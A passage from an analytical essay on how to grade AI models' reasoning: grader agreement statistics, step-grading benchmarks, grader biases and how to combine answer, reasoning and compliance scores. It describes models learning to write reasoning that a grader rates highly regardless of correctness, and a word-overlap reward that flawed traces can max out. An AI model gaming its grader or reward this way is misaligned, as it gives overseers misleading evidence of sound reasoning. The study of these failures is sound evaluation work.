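The two studies counted different things, so the drop from 35.5% in 2024 to under 15% in 2026 doesn't show that models improved. The Japanese ratings are better evidence of progress because the same radiologists judged responses to the same questions. The median rating rose from 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 4 or 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The explanations improved, though the hidden reasoning traces behind them may not have.

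Better accuracy also makes faulty reasoning harder to notice. Suppose every wrong answer has a faulty trace, and so do 10% of correct ones. At 60% accuracy, 100 answers would include 46 faulty traces, 6 of which (13%) end in a correct answer. At 95% accuracy, they would include an average of 14.5 faulty traces, 9.5 of which (66%) end in a correct answer. The more accurate model has far fewer faulty traces, but checking its answers against a key would miss about two-thirds of them.

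## Can people and models grade reasoning reliably?

The trustworthiness of a fault rate depends on the grader who counted the faults. Grading is reliable if different graders give the same trace similar marks, but the marks also have to be correct, because graders can agree and all be wrong. Two physicians who rated the same GPT-4V explanations often disagreed about the image descriptions, and MM-THEBench's grader never saw the images.

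### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of steps that two graders mark the same way. It is high whenever nearly all the steps are correct, because two graders who rarely mark anything wrong will agree on most steps by chance.

Such lopsided sets are common. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 3.17 million automatically labelled reasoning steps, of which only 3.57% were labelled as incorrect. A grader that marked every step correct without reading it would agree with 96.4% of those labels.

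Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two graders marked independently while keeping their own overall shares of correct and wrong marks. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

Suppose a person and a model grade the same 100 steps:

| | Model marks correct | Model marks wrong | Total |
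|---|---|---|---|
| Person marks correct | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Person marks wrong | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The person and the model agree on 90 of the 100 steps. But each marked only six steps wrong, so chance alone would produce an agreement of 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887, and kappa is only 0.11. The model found just one of the six steps that the person thought wrong. If each grader had marked half the steps wrong, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

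Kappa depends on how common the faults are, so kappas from tests with very different fault rates are hard to compare. It also doesn't show the direction of the disagreements, which can matter more than their number. In CRYSTAL's human check, for example, every disagreement was about a match that the program had accepted. On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa penalises a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 1 and 5, so researchers often use a weighted version that penalises large differences more. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more graders.

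Correlation, another common measure, ignores constant differences between graders. A grader who scores every trace two points higher than an expert will correlate perfectly with the expert. Publishing the full table of counts avoids most of these problems, because readers can see how many wrong steps the grader missed and how many correct steps it rejected.

### Can models find the wrong steps?

*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualProcessBench to test how reliably a grader can judge each step of a solution. It contains 2,866 solutions that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for illustrated problems, mostly in mathematics. People labelled each of the 26,950 steps as correct (16,585), wrong (7,691) or, if it contained no reasoning, neutral (2,674). The grader has to mark every step, but neutral steps don't count towards its score. The score is the macro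 F1, the average of the grader's F1 for finding correct steps and its F1 for finding wrong ones.

InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.8 on correct steps but 19.2 on wrong ones, because it labeled almost every step correct. Its overall score was 48.0, slightly below the 50 that the paper gives for random guessing.

The human labels are probably imperfect too. Thirteen people with at least a university degree labeled the steps in three days, or about 690 steps per person per day, and the researchers reviewed about a tenth of the solutions. Mistakes in the labels would lower the score of even a perfect grader.

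*ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProJudgeBench at about the same time. It covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and has 2,400 solutions with 50,118 labelled steps, of which 21.6% are wrong. The grader receives the correct final answer, marks each step and names the type of any error.

PRISM-Bench, by Qian, Wan and colleagues (2025), asks the grader to find a single planted mistake. The researchers took 1,044 visual puzzles from an exercise book and had OpenAI's o3 rewrite the printed solutions as numbered steps. They then picked a step at random and had o3 add an error to it and adjust the later steps to fit. Annotators checked that the position of the error was clear. The grader sees the puzzle and the altered solution and identifies the first wrong step.

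The last column of the table shows the score a grader would get by calling every step correct, calculated from each benchmark's share of wrong steps.

| Benchmark | Measure | OpenAI model | Highest score | Calling every step correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualProcessBench | Macro F1 | GPT-4o, 60.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 62.3 | 40.6 |
| ProJudgeBench | Steps marked correctly | GPT-4o, 85.1% | GPT-4o, 85.1% | 78.4% |
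| PRISM-Bench | First wrong step found | GPT-5, 52.6% | Skywork-R1V3-38B, 62.3% | 0% |

A grader that marked every step correct would score 78.4% on ProJudgeBench. GPT-4o scored 85.1%, only 6.7 points higher, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.5%, below that baseline. GPT-4o's result is therefore weaker than it looks next to its 60.3 on VisualProcessBench. If GPT-4o marked the same share of steps wrong as the experts did, its chance-corrected agreement with them (kappa) would be about 0.56.

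Classifying an error was harder than detecting it. GPT-4o, the best grader overall, identified the correct type for 44.9% of errors. Misread images, which distinguish multimodal reasoning errors from text-only ones, were among the errors it classified least accurately, at 9.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 26.6% of them correctly.

On PRISM-Bench, o3 found only 47.9% of the errors it had written itself. Models that solved more puzzles didn't always find more errors. GPT-5 solved 37.7% of the puzzles and Skywork-R1V3-38B solved 26.9%, but Skywork found more of the errors. Evaluators should therefore test how well a model grades before using it as a grader, rather than simply picking the one with the highest answer accuracy. However, every solution in PRISM-Bench contains an error, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a grader would find fault with a sound solution.

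All of these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have replaced. Current models such as GPT-6 Astra probably find more errors than GPT-4o did, but we can't tell how many more from the published scores. VisualProcessBench was still in use in February 2026, when Li, Huang and colleagues used it to study how much data a specialised step grader needs. Their grader, trained on a well-chosen tenth of the data, matched one trained on all of it. They attribute this mainly to noise in the automatic labels, which limits how much a grader can learn from additional data.

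A grader can be useful even if it often misjudges single steps. Wang and colleagues trained a grader, VisualPRM, that scored 62.0 on their benchmark. When it picked the best of eight solutions InternVL2.5-8B wrote for each problem, average accuracy on seven tests rose from 32.8% to 41.2%. When InternVL2.5-8B picked from its own solutions, accuracy was 33.2%, about the same as picking at random. A grader may rank whole solutions fairly well because averaging over many steps cancels some of its mistakes.

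### Checks against human experts

Graders do better when they have a reference to compare a trace with. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 text-only medical questions. Ten medical experts wrote step-by-step reasoning for each question. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether a model's reasoning supported each expert step. The score is the share of expert steps supported, a form of recall.

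Medical experts scored the same reasoning. When given the expert steps, GPT-4o-mini produced scores that correlated with the experts' at between 0.68 and 0.87 across 12 models. Without those steps, it had to estimate how many steps a question needed and how many were present, and the correlations fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. It also gave much higher scores. The experts' average scores for the 12 models ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, while GPT-4o-mini's ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, which left almost no room to tell good reasoning from bad.

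Even with the expert steps, scores depended on which model did the grading. Larger graders scored Llama-3.3-70B's reasoning between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models scored it between 0.70 and 0.89. GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents to do work that took the experts about 62 hours.

The high correlations may overstate how well the grader would match an independent expert. The paper describes the experts' task in two ways, as counting the steps they themselves considered necessary and as checking for the steps on the prepared list. If the experts used the list, we would expect them to agree with the grader, which used the same one. The score also doesn't account for false statements that the list doesn't cover. In one case, the grader gave credit for an idea that the model had considered and later rejected.

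Checking reasoning against an image is harder. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether an image would persuade people of a message such as "Make coffee at home" and to explain why. They scored each explanation separately from the prediction, so a model could predict wrongly and still get full marks for describing the image accurately.

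Three people judged whether the image supported each explanation, and they agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.680). GPT-5 agreed poorly with the majority (kappa of 0.145). After the researchers studied its mistakes, rewrote the instructions, added five worked examples and switched to GPT-6 Astra, kappa rose to 0.418. Because they made these changes together, the newer model may account for only part of the increase.

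Lee and colleagues then tested the improved grader on 300 new explanations. People accepted 96.4% of the explanations it accepted. In 78.6% of the disagreements, the grader had rejected an explanation that people accepted. Its approval is therefore good evidence that people would find an explanation well grounded, but its rejection is weaker evidence of a fault. An evaluator could use the grader to select well-grounded explanations for training, but counting its rejections would overestimate the fault rate.

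In the same study, people and GPT-5 graded whether each explanation supported the model's prediction, which they could judge from the text alone. People agreed almost perfectly (0.996), and GPT-5 reached 99.6% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on explanations that people accepted and on those they rejected. Reliability therefore depends heavily on the property being graded, and grading this consistency reliably is weak evidence that visual grounding can be graded reliably.

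### A fluent trace can make a wrong answer look right

Graders without an answer key may rely on the trace to decide whether an answer is correct. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested ten text-only graders with and without the trace. The table covers 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% correctly. It gives the paper's results as shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

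| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, no trace | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Right answers rejected, no trace | Right answers rejected, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Seeing the traces led Qwen3-8B to accept most of the wrong answers. In one example, a trace misidentified the girl in a music video, and the rest of the trace was consistent with that mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the traces to catch most of the wrong answers but also rejected nearly half of the right ones. Its overall accuracy still rose, because most of the answers in this set were wrong. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.4%.

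When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, every grader, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading the traces. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible even when it leads to a wrong answer.

They also tested what makes a trace persuasive. They inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into traces from Qwen3-8B. The final answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% with the sentences at the beginning and to 39.2% with them at the end. Four false sentences at the beginning lowered it less, to 23.4%. The acceptance rate apparently depended more on the interruption than on whether the sentences were true.

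A grader that cannot see the image might be even easier to mislead, because it could not check fluent misreadings like those in response B about the library chart.

### How the grading request shifts the score

Evaluators often ask for several scores in one request. A grader may then rate a trace's logic too highly because the trace is clearly written, which psychologists call a halo effect. Grading each criterion in a separate request should reduce this risk.

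Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three language models on 5,003 judgements from seven text benchmarks, both with one criterion per request and with the whole rubric at once. Their main conclusions were the same either way. This is only indirect evidence about halo effects, because the study mainly tested whether cheaper models that return probabilities instead of text could replace ordinary graders, and some scores could have shifted without changing that comparison. Separate requests are still safer, and according to the paper, they increase the cost by a much smaller factor than the number of requests.

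The study also shows why agreement between models does not prove that they are right. On every set of criteria with ordered levels, the graders agreed with one another more than with people. For learners' essays, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between graders and 0.18 between graders and human labels; for an assistant's replies, it was 0.66 and 0.31. When Jev, one of the cheaper models, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, against the 50% expected if their errors were independent. A panel of three models may therefore be unanimous because all three make the same mistake.

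Some of the gap may come from the human labels. The people who rated these texts followed each benchmark's own instructions, which differed from the graders' rubrics. The raters also disagreed with each other. On whole conversations, a typical rater's weighted kappa with the other raters was only 0.29.

Earlier scores can influence later ones, an effect called anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the request also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

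Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 with GPT-4.1. In a smaller test, asking the model to reason step by step didn't reduce the total effect, and neither did warning it to disregard the extra information. The earlier score may not be the only cause, because the request also contained the attempt number and the word "revision". The study used only low earlier scores, so it doesn't show whether a high one would raise later scores.

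A grader that marks the answer and the reasoning in the same conversation may anchor on its first mark. If it gives the answer a 0, for example, it may then score the reasoning lower than it otherwise would. Grading each in a new request, with no record of the other mark, prevents one mark from influencing the other.

Even the order in which a rubric describes its scores can change the score a model gives. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the descriptions of a five-point scale so that they ran from 5 down to 1. GPT-4o changed 20–24% of its scores on four text benchmarks, and Qwen3-8B changed 32–46%. GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 points, so most of the changes were a single point. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a model's average, but they still matter to anyone who relies on the score for a particular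 trace.

Adding an example answer labelled with a score of 5 changed about 45% of GPT-4o's scores. A good example gives the grader useful information, as the expert steps did in MedThink-Bench, so this effect is not necessarily a bias. But scores from before and after such an addition are not comparable, so an evaluator who wants to track progress over time has to keep the whole request fixed, including the order of the rubric.

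### Does a known answer colour the reasoning score?

Graders who know whether the final answer is correct may fault sound steps when it is wrong and overlook mistakes when it is right. The reasoning score would then partly measure answer accuracy.

PRISM-Bench provides some evidence of the first problem. In some of its solutions, all the reasoning is correct and only the final answer is wrong. Qian and colleagues observed that models tend to reinterpret such a solution as a whole and blame earlier, sound steps. The researchers call this "back-propagated blame" and give examples, but don't report how often it happened.

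Knowing the correct answer helps human graders recognise mistakes, but it could also bias them towards reasoning that reaches that answer. VisualProcessBench's annotators and MedThink-Bench's experts had the answer to each question, and ProJudgeBench's annotators had a full reference solution. At least in MedThink-Bench, the experts did not simply reward correct answers. They gave their highest average score to MedGemma-27B, which answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly, and a lower one to o3, which answered 69.2% correctly.

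Some automatic labels for reasoning steps depend on the final answer. To train VisualPRM, Wang and colleagues took a solution up to a given step and had a model complete it 16 times. They labelled the step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. Suppose a solution to the library question begins with response B's false reading, "April is tallest, at 70." If one of the 16 completions also reads March five books too high, it will reach the right answer, 35, and the false reading will be labelled correct. A grader trained on such labels learns partly to predict whether the answer will be right.

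An evaluator could measure the effect by grading the same trace in three versions:

1. Shown: the trace ends with the model's own final answer.
2. Hidden: the evaluator removes the final answer and every sentence that states it.
3. Swapped: the evaluator replaces a right answer with a plausible wrong one, or a wrong answer with the right one.

The grader scores only the steps that are identical in all three versions. In response A to the library chart, these are the readings of 65 for April and 30 for March. The subtraction has to go, because it gives away the answer. The two readings are equally true whether the trace ends in 35, in 25 or in nothing, so their scores should not change. For any set of steps:

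Answer effect = average score when the right answer follows − average score when a wrong answer follows

Hiding the answer shows whether the effect comes from right answers raising approval or wrong answers lowering it. Suppose a grader approves A's readings 95% of the time when 35 follows, 94% when the answer is hidden and 80% when 25 follows. The answer effect is 15 points, and 14 of them come from the grader approving the readings less often when the answer is wrong. The test should also include traces like response B, whose readings are both false. If the grader misses those errors more often when 35 follows than when the answer is hidden, seeing the right answer makes the grader more likely to accept bad reasoning.

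A model should grade each version in a separate request, with the same rubric in the same order, because Kapetanovic, Li, Dou and their colleagues found anchoring and layout effects. Repeated runs would show how much the scores vary even when the version stays the same. Different human graders should see the different versions, since anyone who had seen the answer might remember it.

Even when the answer is hidden, a capable model can work out the answer to the library question from the chart and then judge the trace by whether it is heading towards 35. Hiding the answer may also make grading worse, because a wrong answer is evidence of an error and gives a careful grader good reason to look harder for the cause. The evaluator therefore also needs step labels from people who never saw the model's answer, to check whether the grader finds more or fewer of the real errors when the answer is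 hidden.

Related studies cover only parts of this design. Tu and colleagues tested the reverse, hiding and showing the trace to see how it affected the mark for the answer. Lee and colleagues do not mark the prediction when they grade an explanation, but the explanation usually makes the prediction obvious. CogniRoute's instruction to ignore whether the answer is correct may not be enough, since a similar warning did not reduce the total effect in Kapetanovic and colleagues' anchoring test.

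## Are the three scores distinct, and how should they be combined?

A reliable grader can still measure the wrong quality, for example if its reasoning score mostly reflects answer accuracy. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, and psychologists have had a way to test it since 1959.

### The Campbell and Fiske test

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several qualities by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of one quality by different methods should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree more than measures of different qualities by the same method (discriminant validity). For example, if a teacher's ratings of pupils' honesty correlate more with her ratings of their diligence than with classmates' ratings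 of their honesty, she may mostly be rating how much she likes each pupil.

The two methods for the three scores could be grading by a person and grading by a model. Suppose both grade the same few hundred responses. The correlations below are invented. The diagonal values show how well each grader agrees with itself when grading the responses twice, and the bold values show how well the two graders agree on the same score.

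| | Person: answer | Person: reasoning | Person: compliance | Model: answer | Model: reasoning | Model: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: answer | 0.98 | | | | | |
| Person: reasoning | 0.45 | 0.75 | | | | |
| Person: compliance | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 | | | |
| Model: answer | **0.95** | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.99 | | |
| Model: reasoning | 0.70 | **0.55** | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.85 | |
| Model: compliance | 0.20 | 0.25 | **0.85** | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

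*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) applies the test to assessments of physical strain at work and lists the criteria for reading such a table. The highest values should be on the diagonal. Each bold value should be higher than the correlations between different scores, whether those scores come from one grader or two.

The answer and compliance scores pass easily, but the reasoning score fails. The model's reasoning score correlates at only 0.55 with the person's reasoning score, but at 0.75 with the model's own answer score and 0.70 with the person's answer score. It therefore predicts whether the answer is correct better than it predicts the person's rating of the reasoning.

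Scores for reasoning quality and answer accuracy can be distinct and still correlate. Sound reasoning usually leads to correct answers, so a correlation of zero would be suspicious. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers should use theory to predict which abilities should correlate, then check whether the scores match.

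The test also needs methods that are likely to make different errors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main standard because model graders may share biases. If both methods use model graders, a shared bias could let an invalid score pass the test.

### What the test finds in AI benchmarks

A typical leaderboard measures one quality by one method, as *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) points out, so nobody can apply the test to a single leaderboard. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing many benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks after removing those with unreliable answer extraction or scores too close together. They grouped the remaining benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure,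 such as reasoning, knowledge or refusal of harmful requests, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

Desai and colleagues could not distinguish reasoning from knowledge, because a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. Their method can separate concepts that do differ, since it clearly distinguished refusing harmful requests from refusing harmless ones. They acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's scores on both reasoning and knowledge.

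Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, scoring by a model grader strongly predicted whether two benchmarks would rank models similarly (a coefficient of 0.53). After controlling for this, a shared concept had no positive effect (−0.06). These scores are for whole benchmarks, not reasoning traces, but an evaluator who has one model grade soundness, clarity and compliance could easily have the same problem. The three scores might correlate mainly because they come from the same grader.

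A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John go to the gym and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage gives no way to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons carelessly. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on the other bias benchmarks.

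### Correlation across models

The main results of *Beyond Final Answers* suggest that accuracy and reasoning quality are related, although the paper calls them "largely orthogonal". Across its 20 models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.68 with F1, which measures how well a trace matches the reference steps. The correlation is only 0.23 among the nine models with accuracy above 47%, so F1 adds more information when the models are all fairly good. But nine models are too few to be sure, since the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one.

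F1 correlates even more strongly with the number of steps a model writes than with accuracy. Across the 20 models, its rank correlation is 0.94 with step count and 0.68 with accuracy, so ranking the models by step count would give nearly the same order as ranking them by "reasoning quality". This threatens the score's validity more than its overlap with accuracy does, because we expect good reasoning to go with correct answers but have much less reason to expect it to go with more steps.

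Some of the correlation between accuracy and F1 may come from differences in general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard of text models. The standard statistical method for finding the abilities behind a set of scores produced one dominant factor, which appeared to be a proxy for model size. Accuracy and F1 could likewise rise together because larger models do better on both, in which case measuring one would not be a reliable substitute for measuring the other.

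### Why single questions can differ

Scores that correlate perfectly across models can be unrelated within each model. Suppose three models answer 40%, 60% and 80% of questions correctly, and the same percentages of their reasoning traces are sound. The correlation across models is 1. But if, within each model, correct answers are no more likely than wrong ones to have sound traces, then 24% of the middle model's responses will be correct but unsound and another 24% sound but wrong, so the two scores will differ on nearly half of the questions.

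Real results show a similar contrast between model averages and individual questions. *VG-CoT* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate reasoning from 1 to 5 on use of visual evidence, coherence and completeness. It tested four open models before and after training them on step-by-step explanations linked to regions of the image. Across the eight versions, average reasoning quality and accuracy correlated at about 0.94, but the two did not match on 27–39% of individual questions.

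That figure comes from what Lim and colleagues call the consistency score. A response is consistent if its reasoning scores at least 4 and its answer is correct, or if its reasoning scores at most 3 and its answer is wrong:

Consistency = (good reasoning and correct answer + poor reasoning and wrong answer) / all responses

They also report a "faithful score", which is the accuracy of the responses with good reasoning:

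Faithful score = good reasoning and correct answer / all responses with good reasoning

Despite its name, the faithful score does not measure faithfulness, because it doesn't test whether the reasoning led to the answer. The figures below are percentages, except in the last column, which gives the faithful score minus accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Reasoning quality | Accuracy | Consistency | Faithful score | Difference |
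|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.2 | 48.7 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 10.2 |
| After training | 83.4 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 1.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 76.2 | 58.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 | 11.5 |
| After training | 87.3 | 63.2 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.7 | 64.9 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 4.2 |
| After training | 88.3 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.0 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 1.5 |
| After training | 89.5 | 73.6 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 2.1 |

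Training improved both the reasoning quality and the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B, but its consistency and faithful scores fell, possibly because a high reasoning rating became a weaker sign that the answer was correct. Before training, responses with good reasoning were 11.5 points more accurate than the model's responses overall (last column). After training, the difference was only 3 points. The model had learned to write reasoning that GPT-4o rated highly whether or not the answer was correct. GPT-4o had also written the explanations used in training, so the higher ratings may partly reflect a style that it tends to rate highly.

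When nearly every trace gets a high rating, the consistency and faithful scores both approach ordinary accuracy and add almost nothing to it, as the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B show. Another drawback of the consistency score is that a model with terrible reasoning and only wrong answers would get 100%. If the reasoning score is an average of three whole-number ratings, a response rated 4, 4 and 3 scores 3.67. That falls between the two cut-offs, so the response counts as inconsistent whether its answer is right or wrong.

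### What averages leave out

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and reasons soundly on 50%. The share of responses that pass both tests cannot be more than 50%, because only half of them have sound reasoning. It also cannot be less than 30%, because the 20% with wrong answers and the 50% with unsound reasoning make up at most 70% of the responses. For accuracy a and reasoning score r:

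max(0, a + r − 1) ≤ share passing both ≤ min(a, r)

Between 37.5% and 62.5% of this model's correct answers therefore come with faulty reasoning. The two averages cannot narrow this range, so the evaluator has to count the responses that pass both tests.

The four responses to the library chart show the same problem with three scores. Three responses meet both requirements, three have the correct answer and two have fully sound reasoning. Only response A passes on all three scores, but the totals could be the same if none or two did.

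### Five ways to report the scores

An evaluator can report the three scores separately, add them up with weights, set a minimum for each, report only the lowest, or report the share of responses that pass every test. The choice can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model P scores 90% for accuracy, 50% for reasoning and 90% for compliance, while model Q scores 75% on all three. P ranks higher on an equally weighted average (about 77% to 75%), but Q ranks higher if only the lowest score counts (75% to 50%).

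| Rule | Model P | Model Q | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 90%, 50%, 90% | 75%, 75%, 75% | Depends on the use |
| Weighted sum: accuracy 50%, reasoning 30%, compliance 20% | 78% | 75% | P |
| Weighted sum: accuracy 30%, reasoning 50%, compliance 20% | 70% | 75% | Q |
| Minimum of 60% on each | Fails | Passes | Q |
| Worst score | 50% | 75% | Q |
| Share of responses passing all three | 45% | 40% | P |

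Given only the three average scores, the share in the last row could be anywhere from 30% to 50% for P and from 25% to 75% for Q. In this example, P's failures tend to occur in the same responses, while Q's are spread over many different ones.

A weighted sum is convenient for ranking, but the ranking can depend on the weights chosen. P beats Q whenever reasoning has a weight below 37.5%, and the data are not enough to tell whether the weight should be that low. The weights also change the order of two real models in *Beyond Final Answers*, where Qwen3-VL-8B had an accuracy of 57.7% and an F1 of 0.659, and Qwen3-VL-32B had 49.2% and 0.718. With equal weights, the smaller model leads by 0.618 to 0.605. If accuracy counts for 30% and F1 for 70%, the larger model leads by 0.650 to 0.634. A weighted sum also treats a point of F1 and a point of accuracy as comparable, although F1 depends heavily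 on length.

A minimum on each score prevents high accuracy from making up for very poor reasoning. However, a model fails whether it misses a minimum narrowly or by a wide margin. Minimums on average scores also guarantee little about individual responses. Q passes every minimum in the table, but 60% of its responses fail at least one test.

Reporting only the lowest score has a similar advantage, but which score is lowest depends on how strict each scale is. In MM-THEBench, every model scored at most 40% on step precision and at least 90 on freedom from false content. An evaluator who reported only the lower of these would report precision for every model.

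The share of responses that pass all three tests is the most useful single figure for someone who needs them to be good in every respect. Wang and Zang's recalculated accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if its reasoning scores at least 0.5, is a two-test version. However, this kind of figure depends on the cut-off, and a developer can't tell from it which test a response failed.

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by publishing the number of responses with each combination of results. Three pass-or-fail scores have only eight possible combinations. Readers can use those eight counts to calculate every figure in the table above, with whatever weights or minimums suit them. They can also calculate the hidden fault rate, which they cannot get from separate averages. If a score is continuous, such as F1, evaluators should also publish it for each response so that readers can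 choose their own cut-off.

### Putting the answer first

Another way to combine the scores is to rank them by importance. The grader prefers the response with the correct answer and compares the reasoning only when the answers are equally good. This is a lexicographic rule, named after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. Under this rule, response B to the library chart beats response C because its answer is correct, even though B misread both bars and C made only a subtraction error.

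Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, used such a rule in M-JudgeBench, a test in which a grader picks the better response in each of 3,712 pairs. They instructed three specialised graders to prioritise the most accurate answer and then consider whether the reasoning is thorough and correct. Other models received different prompts.

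The table shows how often graders made the right choice in two kinds of response pairs. In the first, both answers are correct, but one response contains a planted misreading of the image. In the second, one response gives only a short correct answer, and the other gives detailed reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Grader | Added instruction | Both answers correct, one misreads the image | Short correct answer against detailed wrong one |
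|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Reward | Yes | 83.5% | 5.2% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Yes | 80.2% | 4.2% |
| R1-Reward | Yes | 79.8% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 99.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | No | 96.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 93.6% | 4.4% |

When the answers were equally good, the graders were fairly good at comparing the reasoning. But when choosing between a short correct answer and a detailed wrong one, the three graders instructed to prioritize the answer still chose the wrong one about 95% of the time.

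Chen and colleagues attribute these choices to a bias towards long, well-structured responses. That may be part of the explanation, but they built these pairs from questions on which none of the models they sampled had produced correct reasoning, so the graders may have been unable to solve them either. A grader that judges the wrong answer to be correct will choose it even if it follows the rule perfectly. An evaluator with an answer key can avoid this problem by marking the answers with a program and using the grader only to compare the reasoning.

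### Combining scores in a training reward

The choice of rule matters even more in training, because a model will learn whatever behaviour earns the most reward. *Beyond Final Answers* proposes a reward that combines the final answer with the F1 of the reasoning steps:

Reward = 0.65 + 0.35 × F1, if the answer is correct

Reward = 0.3 × 0.35 × F1, if the answer is wrong

The paper calls this reward multiplicative and contrasts it with an additive one, in which a model can earn points for the answer and the reasoning independently. But among correct answers, the new reward is additive too, since it gives a fixed 0.65 for the answer and up to 0.35 for the steps. If C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, we can write both cases as a single formula:

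Reward = 0.65C + 0.105F1 + 0.245 × C × F1

Only the last term multiplies the two scores, so a correct guess with no matching steps still earns 0.65, and a trace that matches the reference perfectly but ends in a wrong answer earns 0.105. A reward of C × F1 would be zero in both cases, but it might give a weak model too little reward to learn from.

The F1 used in training is also cruder than the one used in evaluation. It counts two steps as a match if their word overlap exceeds 0.3. Suppose the three steps of response A are the reference for the library chart. "April is tallest, at 70" shares four of its five words with "April is tallest, at 65", so they match. All three of response B's steps match this way, and B earns the full reward of 1, the same as A. Response C's steps also match, but its answer is wrong, so it earns 0.105. The reward is therefore no better than plain accuracy at telling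 A from B.

The researchers compared several rewards by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The curriculum version starts by rewarding only format and accuracy, then introduces the new reward, with easier examples first.

| Training reward | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.9% | 0.480 | 0.898 | 0.347 |
| Answer only | 44.3% | 0.429 | 0.803 | 0.308 |
| Additive | 44.9% | 0.426 | 0.983 | 0.284 |
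| New reward | 41.4% | 0.633 | 0.975 | 0.489 |
| New reward with curriculum | 47.5% | 0.633 | 0.963 | 0.493 |

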